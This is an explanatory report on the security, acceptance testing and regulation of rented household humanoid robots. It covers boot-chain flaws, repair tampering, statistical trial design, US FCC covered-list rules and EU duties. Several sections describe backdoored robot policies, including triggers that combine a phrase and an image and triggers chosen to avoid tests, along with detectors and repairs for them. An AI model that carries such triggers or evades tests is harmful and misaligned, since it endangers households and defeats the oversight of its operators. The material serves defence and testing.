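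- In February 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that somebody with physical access to an AGX Orin could load untrusted code through its recovery mode. NVIDIA had already released a fix.
- In October 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in how UEFI authenticates on Orin modules, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*.
- In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that let somebody with physical access interfere with the start-up of Xavier, Orin and Thor modules. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* lists possible effects that include running the attacker's own code. NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* describes an unsafe default setting that could expose encrypted data or allow tampering.

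On 3 September 2026, Kaiser published in *Security Advisory* a way to bypass secure boot on the same three series. An attacker with physical access could gain full administrator rights early in the start-up and read the key to the robot's encrypted storage. Every signature remained valid because the mistake was in a start-up script supplied by NVIDIA. Kaiser works for ONEKEY, a firm that sells security analysis, but NVIDIA told the firm in June that it had reproduced the flaw.

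NVIDIA had fixed three branches of its software by the time Kaiser published, but not version 38, which runs only on the Thor modules T5000 and T4000. Manufacturers could move to a newer branch, version 39.2.2, which NVIDIA now offers for both modules, but they would then have to retest their policies on a different operating system. Those who can't update immediately can put a password on the start-up menu and burn their own encryption key into the fuses in place of the default.

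Attestation might have exposed this attack if the unit measures its start-up options and configuration files, but Kaiser did not test whether it does. The attack requires physical access, which a repairer who has the robot for two weeks would have.

A module's name on a specification sheet doesn't tell a buyer which of the features in NVIDIA's guides the robot's manufacturer has switched on. NEO's Jetson Thor belongs to an affected series, for example, but the risk to any one NEO depends on its software version and 1X's settings. Surve and colleagues state that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware, but the experiment they cite is the one on ABB's control panel. Their security scores for three humanoids (Agility's Digit, Unitree's G1 EDU and SoftBank's Pepper) are based on data sheets and other documents, not on tests of the robots. A fleet buyer should ask the manufacturer whether it has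 burned its own keys, whether UEFI checks the operating system, which files the attestation report covers, and who may request one. The buyer should then ask to see a unit with a harmlessly altered file fail the check.

### Opening the casing

The key in the TPM identifies only the robot's main computer. A dishonest repairer could leave unit 417's main computer untouched and replace a joint controller, or add a small board on the cable between them that alters commands on their way to the motors. Neither change would appear in the attestation report. The repairer could also move the computer into another robot's body, which would then identify itself as unit 417.

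After a repair, the rental company can compare the boards and cables with photographs of the approved design, and the serial numbers with the repair record. Seals on the casing show if someone has opened it, but every repairer has to open it, so the repairer should fit new numbered seals and report the numbers. For the main computer, Surve and colleagues describe a fine mesh of wires around the circuit board that detects drilling or cutting and can shut the device down.

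Visual inspection can miss a defective part. In one experiment, researchers altered the design file of a 3D-printed drone propeller to weaken it. The propeller passed a visual inspection but broke in flight. A replacement finger or knee could have a similar hidden defect that only a load test would reveal.

### Repair and the owner's own software

Attestation can also work against the robot's owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that owners often must not be able to extract or change the keys that sign reports, since they could then forge one. They also describe a manufacturer that releases its learned model only to devices that pass attestation, partly to hide the model from its own customers. If an independent repairer fits a sound elbow from another company, or an owner installs an operating system that keeps camera images at home, the report changes and the manufacturer's server withholds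 the model, making a working robot useless. Only the manufacturer can fix this, and it may prefer to sell its own replacement parts.

The usual reply is that owners can hold their own keys. This doesn't require letting them forge reports, because they mainly need the right to decide which software counts as approved. *RFC 9334* allows owners to run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices they own, or to list a device's key directly in their own verifier. A modified robot then truthfully reports that it is running the owner's software, and the owner's verifier accepts the report.

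Giving owners control over secure boot is harder. A Jetson Thor accepts 16 signing keys, and the manufacturer can revoke all but the last. The manufacturer could reserve one for the rental company, but any of the 16 can sign a complete start-up image, so the rental company could replace the manufacturer's boot loader as well as add its own software. If the manufacturer burned the same fuses into every robot it sold, that key would also work on other customers' robots. It would be safer to leave the fuses to the manufacturer and let the owner add a key to UEFI, which checks the operating system.

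An owner's key doesn't oblige the manufacturer's cloud service, an insurer or a care provider to accept a modified robot. Sometimes they will have a good reason to refuse. A robot whose elbow strength is unknown could drop a person, so the manufacturer could fairly refuse to enable lifting until somebody has tested the elbow. Switching off the robot's speech or withholding its security fixes because of the elbow would be much harder to justify.

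## Testing whether a reprogrammed unit behaves as intended

Unit 417 can come back from repair with exactly the approved files and still drop a plate. Attestation doesn't measure how the new elbow bends or how well the policy the rental company approved works. Engineers can't calculate the effect of a change from the model either. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Success* that modern robot policies are too complex for that, so the only way to judge a change is to run the robot and measure what it does.

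### A short test for the unit and a long one for the release

Technicians will not test every repaired unit on hundreds of chores. A repair mostly affects things they can measure directly, so they can have the unit touch ten marks on a board, press on a scale and stop on command from its top speed. If a properly calibrated arm lands within 3 mm of each mark, the first touch would probably reveal a 2-degree error in shoulder calibration, which moves the hand by about 20 mm.

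A new policy needs a much longer test, because it can change the robot's behaviour in any task. The rental company could run the acceptance test like this:

1. It records a baseline by running the current release on a fixed list of tasks and saving the scores, camera images, commands and forces. Last year's figures won't do, because the joints have worn since then.
2. It runs the new release on the same tasks with the same robots, alternating between the two versions. The people who score the attempts don't know which version they are watching.
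3. It adds safety cases that ordinary chores rarely produce, such as a dummy hand in the way of the gripper, a full cup near the edge of a table, or a network failure while the robot is carrying something.
4. Before the first trial, it writes down the results that would lead it to accept or reject the release. Otherwise a team with a deadline can always find a reason to excuse a bad result.

### Figure's trials in 30 homes

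Figure's September 2026 trials followed several of these rules, though their purpose was to show what a new policy could do. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, evaluated the policies blind and used one frozen version per task in all 30 homes. The robots had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. They got no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if somebody had to step in for safety.

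Figure compared two policies that differed only in whether it had first trained them on its large dataset of human behaviour. A post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts from the company's chart.

| Task | Without the dataset | With the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Putting away toys | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 (40%) |
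| Making beds | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

These are the company's own figures, and nobody has peer-reviewed them, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out. They also cover only three chores, so they don't show the robot can do half of all housework.

Even if the scoring was perfect, the 56% is an estimate. With 420 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error would be

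1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.047,

or about 5 percentage points either way. But the attempts weren't fully independent. Each home hosted 14 on average, and a dark room or a cramped bedroom could affect many of them. If results within a home had a correlation of just 0.1, the 420 attempts would be worth only 420/(1 + 13 × 0.1) ≈ 183 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 7 points. A company with a fixed number of trials should therefore spread them over as many homes as it can.

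### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the rental company's policy also succeeds 56% of the time, and a new release lowers the rate to 46%. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. With these rates,

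*n* = 7.84 × (0.2464 + 0.2484)/0.01 ≈ 388,

so the company needs about 390 trials of each version. The number depends heavily on the size of the drop:

| Success rate falls from 56% to | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 36% | about 95 |
| 46% | about 390 |
| 51% | about 1,560 |

Figure's time limits allow an average of about ten minutes per chore. If resetting the room takes another five, 780 trials would occupy one robot for 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

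Robotics researchers typically run far fewer trials, about 10 to 60 in each setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). With 50 trials of each version, the company would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the ten-point drop. If it accepted any release that wasn't significantly worse, it would accept this one about five times out of six.

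A better rule would be for the company to accept the new release only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions rules out a drop of more than ten points. If the two versions are equally good, the company needs about 390 trials of each to give the new one an 80% chance of passing. With fewer trials, the main risk is delaying a good release rather than accepting a bad one.

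The overall success rate can also hide a serious change. If bed-making fell from 67% to 47% and toy-tidying rose from 40% to 60%, the total would stay at 56%, but a customer who rents the robot to make beds would get worse service. Checking each of the three chores for a ten-point drop takes a total of about 1,100 trials per version.

### Fewer trials through early stopping

An ordinary statistical test becomes less reliable if testers run 50 trials, look at the result and add another 50 when it is unclear, because each extra look increases the chance of a false result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a test, STEP, that allows testers to look after every trial, up to a maximum number of trials set in advance. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

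A later method, N-SCORE, comes from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues and also works with partial credit. It keeps a running evidence score *X*, which starts at 1. To check whether a new release is worse, the company runs each version once, gives the old one a score *a* and the new one a score *b*, both between 0 and 1, and updates

*Xₙ*₊₁ = *Xₙ* × [1 + ξ(*a* − *b*)].

The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each result changes *X*, and the method adjusts it as results come in. With ξ fixed at 0.5, *X* grows by 50% when only the old release succeeds, halves when only the new one does, and otherwise stays the same. The company stops and rejects the new release if *X* reaches 20. If the new release is at least as good as the old one, *X* doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If only the old release succeeded in each of the first eight trials,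 *X* would pass 20, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26.

Snyder and colleagues applied early stopping to five real-robot comparisons that originally used 50 runs per policy. With pass-or-fail scores, this reduced the number of runs by 16–25%. Giving partial credit for six to eight stages of each task increased the reduction to about 45%. In simulation, the reduction reached about 70%.

The number of runs saved depends on how different the policies are. Even with partial credit, the comparison on one of the five real-robot tasks was still inconclusive after 50 runs, and an old and a new release may differ much less than those policies did. Partial credit can also give nearly full marks to a robot that does something dangerous, such as clearing a table but dropping the last plate on somebody's foot.

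If a contractor delivers five candidate policies, the company has ten pairs to compare. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more trials to pairs whose policies are hard to tell apart. The method needed up to 50% fewer real-robot trials than other statistically rigorous methods. It can use simulation to decide what to test first, but only real trials count towards the ranking.

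### Counting harm separately

A success rate doesn't distinguish a badly folded towel from an attempt in which somebody had to stop the robot. It can also count harmful attempts as successes. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on simulated household tasks with explicit safety rules, such as those against spilling, tipping or colliding. The robot broke a rule in 6–21% of successful runs. Two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often this happened.

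Robots can look safe by doing very little. Some policies without extra training seemed safe in 78–83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs where they touched anything. The rental company's acceptance rules should therefore set a maximum for harmful events among attempts in which the robot did something, and a minimum for how often it tries.

Serious harm should be so rare that a good release causes none during the test. If the chance of harm in one trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that satisfies

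(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without harm, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

If testing shows that a robot causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do ten tasks a day could still cause almost ten harmful events a day. To show with 95% confidence that the whole fleet would average less than one harmful event a year, a company would need about 11 million trials, all without harm.

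A single harmful event during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The company should decide beforehand whether to run 3,000 trials and accept no events, or about 4,750 and accept one. One event might be tolerable if it is a broken glass but not if it is a burn. Stopping early doesn't help, because 30 trials give only 30 chances to observe harm.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble everyday use. Suppose a backdoor's trigger turns up once in 100,000 ordinary tasks. The chance that it appears at least once in 3,000 trials is

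1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03,

or 3%. The fleet, at 10,000 tasks a day, would encounter it every ten days on average. An attacker who knows the test can do better still, by choosing something that never occurs in it. No number of ordinary trials would then find the backdoor.

### Simulation as evidence

A simulator can run 3,000 trials overnight, but a clean result mainly shows that the policy is safe in the simulator. How far that result applies to a real robot depends on what the company wants to learn.

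Simulators are fairly good at predicting success rates. In *X2Real* (2026), researchers copied a real test booth into a simulator, including its lighting and objects. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks. For the total score the correlation was 0.84, and the policy did worse at tasks that need precision. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in every real attempt and 80% of the simulated ones, but it went about it differently in simulation. A test of how the robot moves near people therefore couldn't rely on that simulator.

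High correlations between simulated and real performance often come from comparing very different policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that a policy that does much better in its simulator will probably do better on a real robot too. The difference between a policy before and after an update is usually smaller, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual correlation measure can be unstable when policies have similar success rates. Safety is even harder to predict from simulation, and Peng and colleagues found only partial agreement between their simulator and a real robot arm.

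The company can correct a simulator's bias with a small number of real trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes. Suppose a policy succeeds in 66% of 10,000 simulated tasks. The company picks 100 of those tasks at random and repeats them on a real robot. The policy succeeds in 54 of them on the robot, compared with 64 in the simulator. The simulator overestimated the success rate on this sample by ten percentage points, and subtracting those from the original 66% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

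The benefit depends on how often the two agree on individual tasks. If they gave the same result in 80 of the 100 tasks, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 130 real trials. That would usefully reduce the number of real trials needed, but not eliminate them.

### Running the old and new policies side by side

The company can reduce the number of trials by giving both releases the same starting positions, objects and lighting, so that a difficult towel counts against both. Suppose that in 20% of these matched pairs only the old release succeeds, and in 10% only the new one does. Detecting the ten-point difference then takes about 230 pairs, instead of 390 unmatched trials of each version. The saving disappears if the results depend more on luck than on the starting conditions.

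Testers can also feed recorded camera images to the original and reprogrammed policies and compare their commands without moving a robot. This works well when the policy wasn't supposed to change. If the manufacturer has updated only the operating system, the same images should produce almost the same commands, and a large difference needs an explanation. After retraining, though, many commands will differ harmlessly. The recordings also can't show what would happen next, because a robot that moves its hand differently gets a different picture a moment later. Testers can use the comparison to choose which tasks to repeat on a real robot, but not to determine whether the new movement is safe.

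Neither method finds a fault that both releases share. If a backdoor came with the base model, the old and new policies may respond to its trigger in the same way and pass the comparison.

### Looking for triggers on purpose

Testers can improve their chances of finding a hidden trigger by showing the robot many unusual objects and phrases rather than waiting for one to appear. Triggers that combine an object and a phrase require many more trials. One published attack, for example, works only when a certain word in the instruction and a mark in the camera image appear together. Testing 500 objects and 200 phrases separately takes 700 trials, but testing every pair takes 100,000. Putting 50 objects in each scene reduces this to 2,000 trials, since ten scenes cover all the objects. However, the clutter may hide some objects from the camera and cause failures unrelated to any trigger.

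Testers also have to recognise the response, which may look like ordinary clumsiness. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that examines the policy's internal activity as well as its input. The detector learns what is normal from runs that the company trusts to be free of triggers, then flags activity that departs from that pattern. The researchers trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, against three kinds of backdoor.

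| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the task fail | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| Opens the gripper | 74% | 0% |

On a real robot arm, the detector caught every triggered run without a false alarm, a good result for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger. But part of the detector chooses which of the policy's layers to monitor only after it has confirmed a suspicious run on a familiar task. A company that has never encountered the trigger might therefore get weaker protection than these results suggest. The detector also can't respond to a trigger that nobody shows the robot, so a search without alarms doesn't prove that the policy is clean.

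If the search finds a trigger, the company can use it to repair the policy. *TMT* reports training compromised policies to respond to images containing the trigger as they would to the same scenes without it. Success with the trigger present rose to between 92% and 96%, while normal performance changed by at most 2.2%. This could help a company that has no earlier clean model to restore, but it wouldn't remove other backdoors the search missed.

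### Limits that the policy cannot change

Testing will miss some faults, so the robot needs limits that are separate from the policy and still apply when the policy is wrong. One of Figure's newer policies controls every joint in the robot, from the legs to the individual fingers, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. Unless something checks its commands, a bad policy with this much control can use the robot's full speed and strength.

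A safety controller is a small, separate computer between the main computer and the motors. It checks each command against fixed limits and reduces or blocks any that exceeds them. To be independent, it needs its own measurements of joint position and force, because an intruder could falsify readings that pass through the main computer. It also needs its own signing key. Ordinary updates should not be able to modify it, so changing a limit would require a technician to open the casing and press a switch. An intruder who took over the main computer, as Laflamme did on the G1, then could not switch off the limits.

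Speed is the simplest limit. The energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², so a 4-kilogram arm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The lower speed also cuts the stopping distance from 20 centimetres to about 3, if the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then decelerates at 5 metres per second squared.

**Force** is harder to limit because opening a tight jar takes more force than hurting a child's finger. The controller could allow a strong grip only in certain situations, but a compromised policy could falsely report that the robot is holding a jar. The controller would need information that doesn't come from the policy, such as readings from a sensor that detects people nearby. Soft coverings, which Figure uses on its latest robot to reduce pinching, help regardless of what the software does.

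Location limits keep the robot away from stairs or out of a nursery. If the limit relies on the policy's own map to locate the robot, a wrong map defeats it. Magnetic strips on the floor, like those some robot vacuums detect, would be more reliable. They also suit rented robots, because each new household can lay its own strips without changing any software.

An industrial arm can usually stop by cutting power and applying its brakes. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody, so its safety controller has to make it sit or crouch first. Balancing can require faster leg movements than a strict speed limit would allow. If a learned model does the balancing, the emergency stop depends on the kind of software it is supposed to guard against. A wheeled base or a wide, stable stance makes it much easier to keep the emergency stop independent of that software.

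The acceptance test should include the safety controller. Testers can send commands above each limit and confirm that the motors don't execute them. They should repeat this after every repair, since a technician with access to the switch could have changed a limit.

### Harm within the limits

A robot can do serious harm with slow, gentle movements. It can unlock the front door, turn on a hob or put the wrong tablets in a pill box. The backdoor that opens the gripper uses almost no force, but it could make the robot drop a knife. A light push could injure someone at the top of a flight of stairs.

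A robot can spy without moving. Figure's latest robot has cameras in its palms for seeing inside cupboards, according to Genbeta, and the same cameras could photograph letters or medicines. Remote operation provides another way to spy. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* advises buyers to find out what the robot records and what happens to the recordings.

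These risks need different controls. The home router can restrict which servers the robot contacts, and a mechanical cover can block a camera. A lock or hob can require confirmation from a person on a separate device, so that the robot's software can't supply it. A compromised robot can still do harm with these controls in place. They mainly reduce the number of serious things it can do without anybody noticing.

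### Watching the fleet after release

After release, a fleet that does 10,000 tasks a day does more in an hour than most laboratories do in a month. A sample of 390 tasks is enough to detect a ten-point drop in the success rate, so the company could detect one in less than an hour if it knew which tasks had failed. The robot's own reports are unreliable, because a policy that misclassifies a towel as folded will record a success. The company could instead ask a random sample of households and combine their answers with events that the safety controller counts independently, such as falls and blocked commands.

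Suppose the fleet normally has 20 safety stops a day. Random variation alone would produce 34 or more about once a year, so 34 is a reasonable threshold for an investigation. The company should also count stops separately for each release. Fifty robots running the new version should have about one stop a day between them. Five in a day would be a strong warning, even though the fleet's total would barely change.

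Total failure counts can still miss a backdoor that affects only five homes. Investigators should look for patterns, such as failures in different households that occur after the same phrase, around the same object or on the same date. They can do much of this with short event records, and collect video only when a household agrees.

A trigger detector could help, but it could produce many false alarms across a fleet. At the rates in the table above, a fleet doing 10,000 tasks a day would have between zero and about 860 a day. Stopping the whole fleet for each one would make the fleet useless. A single alarm might instead make the robot pause, put down what it is holding and ask the household whether to continue.

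The company should agree on the signs that justify a wider stop before it releases anything:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| An injury that the software may have caused | Stop that function on every unit with the same release |
| The same unexplained harmful act in two homes, after the same object or phrase | Stop every unit with that policy |
| Unauthorised changes to safety limits on more than one unit | Stop the fleet |
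| Correctly signed software that nobody at the company approved | Block all updates and stop every unit that installed it |
| Too many safety stops, but no harm | Halt the release and investigate; return to the old version if it is still safe |

One person on duty should be able to order a stop, because someone else could be injured while staff wait for a meeting. Restarting should need two people and a written explanation of the cause. The stop command is also a target, since somebody who steals it could disable 1,000 robots at once. It should therefore only make a robot put things down, sit and wait, and never carry new software. Households that depend on the robot need a person they can call when it stops, even if the stop was a false alarm.

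## What the law requires when robot software is changed

A rental company that installs its own policy in 1,000 androids may take on legal duties that used to belong to the manufacturer, depending on the country and how much the change affects the robots. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law written for household androids, so the duties come from laws on radio equipment, consumer products, machinery and connected devices.

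In the US, a robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth generally needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator, before anyone can import or sell it. The company that holds the authorisation is responsible for keeping the robot within the FCC's rules. If an operator or repairer modifies the robot without that company's permission, that person becomes responsible instead. These rules mostly cover radio signals, so a robot can comply with all of them and still handle objects unreliably.

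The Consumer Product Safety Act, which covers physical safety, treats an importer as a manufacturer. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, normally within 24 hours of learning about it. No federal law prescribes how to test or sign an update for a household robot. After an injury, the victim would usually sue under state law. The manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that somebody else had altered the robot in a way the manufacturer could not have foreseen.

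### The FCC's listing of foreign-produced robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorisation, so companies can generally no longer import or sell new models of these robots in the US.

The listing applies to ground robots weighing over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that sense their surroundings, connect to a network and work at a distance from a human operator. According to the law firm Steptoe, the definition explicitly includes humanoids, and the covered software includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere. A manufacturer can't avoid the rule by running the robot's AI model in the cloud. Robot vacuums and lawn mowers can also count, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced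 Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), but fixed industrial arms do not.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the US and it meets the government's Buy American standard. That standard normally requires domestic parts to make up more than 65% of the cost of all parts. The threshold rises in 2029, to 75% according to Steptoe or 70% according to K&L Gates. It is also unclear how strictly the 65% applies. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the standard generally waives the parts test for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include robots on general sale. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's FAQ, describes the 65% as a requirement for any robot claimed to be domestic.

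Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorised before the listing, and owners can keep using the robots they have. A new variant of an old model needs its own authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

The maker of a new foreign model can ask for a conditional approval, which exempts a robot or a whole class of robots from the listing. Only the Department of War, the current name of the Defense Department, can grant one. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. The company must disclose its owners, its parts, the origin of its software and who is responsible for updating it, and must present a timetable for manufacturing in the US.

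### Why updates needed a waiver

The FCC normally lets manufacturers make small changes to authorised equipment without applying for a new authorisation. It calls these permissive changes, and they can include software updates. In October 2025 it changed its rules to exclude equipment on the Covered List, so adding robots to the list would have blocked even security fixes for robots that people already owned.

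The FCC prevented this with a waiver on the same day. According to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), robots authorised before 28 July can keep receiving software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. The FCC had been slower with drones, listing them on 22 December 2025 and issuing a waiver 30 days later. In May 2026 it extended the waivers for drones and routers to 2029, reasoning that blocking security patches could create security risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*.

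It is less clear whether the waiver covers new abilities. It includes updates that keep a robot working, and a control policy that lets an android iron shirts fits neither of the FCC's examples, which are security patches and compatibility with other operating systems. A manufacturer could argue that a new control policy doesn't change the radio characteristics the FCC approved, but the listing includes model weights in the robot's software.

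Hardware changes need a separate waiver. A manufacturer would therefore have to apply for one before adding a protected chip for attestation to an already authorised robot, even though the change would make the robot safer.

The waiver may also end while many of the robots are still in use. If the FCC doesn't extend it, an android bought in January 2027 could lose its security updates after two years. The FCC has proposed making some of its waivers permanent, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

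### Place of production and the quality of software

In a determination quoted by the FCC, the government warns that attackers could use a robot's network connection to "manipulate the data and physical operation" of the machine, spy on Americans or take control remotely. It cites incidents including the UniPwn flaw, the tunnel in Unitree's robot dogs and a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed cameras, microphones and home maps. According to K&L Gates, the last of these reportedly affected as many as 7,000 robots.

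These incidents are good evidence that connected robots can be dangerous, but weaker evidence for classifying them by where they were built. Suppose a factory in Ohio builds an android from $12,000 worth of parts, including $7,600 worth of American ones. The domestic share is 63%, so the robot is foreign-produced under the strict 65% test. If the factory replaces an imported $400 battery with an American one at the same price, the share rises to 67% and the robot becomes domestic, even though its software is the same.

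Domestic software can be compromised too, as it was at SolarWinds, a Texas company. The flaws in how NVIDIA's Jetson modules start up affect robots wherever they are assembled. The exemption for authorised models also allows existing foreign robots to stay on sale with their flaws.

The best argument for the rule is that a technical audit covers only the software installed at the time. Whoever controls the updates can change that software later, and a foreign government might force a company under its jurisdiction to do so. But the location of the factory also doesn't reliably show who controls the updates, since an android built in Ohio could get them from a company in Shenzhen. The application for a conditional approval includes a question about who supplies the updates, but a robot that already counts as domestic doesn't need that approval.

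The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* supports the listing and describes it as mainly a national security measure, but also as industrial policy that protects American manufacturers from competition. K&L Gates likewise reads the approval process as based on manufacturing commitments rather than a purely technical audit. A robot's legal status therefore doesn't prove that its software is safe.

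### Changes in the US since August 2026

By late October seven companies had conditional approvals for robots. The approved household products include Husqvarna's robotic lawn mowers and a floor cleaner from the Californian company Matic. None of the approvals is for a product that Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) describes as a humanoid. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, the first two approvals have no expiry date but depend on the company keeping to its manufacturing plan and on further vetting of its products.

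On 22 October the FCC granted its first hardware waiver for robots. For one year, it lets Intel modify automated vehicles already working in its factories. The Legal 500 notes that earlier hardware waivers helped companies keep manufacturing a product, whereas this one covers machines in use. A rental company that wants to fit a redesigned elbow to a foreign-made android may need a similar waiver. The company would learn little from Intel's waiver because the FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential.

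Since 13 October the FCC has also refused to authorise certain products containing chips or other logic-bearing parts from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. That rule doesn't cover parts from every foreign robot maker, so an American android could still contain a joint controller from a company whose own new robots cannot be sold in the US.

The FCC has proposed lowering the limit on foreign-produced robots that a company can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates. On 28 October President Trump ordered trade negotiations over robots and said he might impose tariffs depending on the outcome, as Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports.

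Congress has been considering a narrower ban. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July contains the GUARD Act (Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment). The act would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). In early December, the House and Senate were expected to release an agreed final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, which covers the bill's chip provisions but not humanoids. It was therefore still uncertain whether the GUARD Act would become law, and it wouldn't apply to private households even if it did.

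### European duties on updates and support

The EU regulates manufacturers' duties after a sale in much more detail. Several of its laws are being phased in, and the dates below come from the adopted texts.

| EU law | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | Internet-connected radio equipment, including most home robots | 1 August 2025 |
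| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from products placed on the market after this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Physical safety, including protection of safety software | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | Secure design, updates and support | 11 December 2027 |

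The Cyber Resilience Act applies to nearly all connected products. The manufacturer must fix security flaws and provide free security updates throughout a support period. This period must last at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time, and longer if buyers can reasonably expect the product to last longer. The maker of a $20,000 android that should last ten years would therefore find it hard to justify only five years of support. Before paying, the buyer must be able to see the month and year when support ends.

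Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later, which would help someone who buys a robot that has been in storage. Where automatic security updates are suitable, the manufacturer must switch them on by default and let users postpone or refuse them. The robot must also protect its programs and settings against unauthorised changes, which effectively rules out accepting update packages that anyone can make.

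Under the Act, users must be able to erase their data and settings permanently and easily, but the Act does not explicitly require an ownership voucher or a way to cancel the seller's access when a robot is resold. A manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but it doesn't have to give anyone its signing keys.

The reporting duties are already binding, and they cover products sold before the rest of the Act applies. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its robots has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines would apply if attackers used a flaw like UniPwn against robots in European homes today, but not if researchers only demonstrated the flaw.

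### Safety software under the Machinery Regulation

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep evidence of any change to it, whether legitimate or not. It must also keep a record of new safety software versions for five years. The 2006 Machinery Directive, which applies until then, has no comparable rules on corruption.

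However, a household android might not count as machinery. The Regulation excludes domestic appliances that already fall under EU rules for radio or low-voltage equipment, as robot vacuums normally do. It is unsettled whether a robot that also lifts, carries and opens doors is such an appliance. If it is, the Radio Equipment Directive would cover its safety instead. Under the European Commission's general guidance, a major change to the robot's performance or purpose would then count as creating a new product, and whoever made the change would count as its manufacturer.

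Where the Machinery Regulation applies, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. The modification can be purely digital. It is substantial if the manufacturer had not planned for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

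### A new policy in 1,000 rented units

Suppose the rental company operates in the EU and replaces the policy in all 1,000 androids in 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own definition of a substantial modification, which covers this change if it affects whether the robot meets the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose the manufacturer assessed it for. The company could therefore become a manufacturer under one law and not the other.

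| What the rental company does | Manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation? | Manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a policy for the same chores, within limits the manufacturer assessed | Probably not | Probably not |
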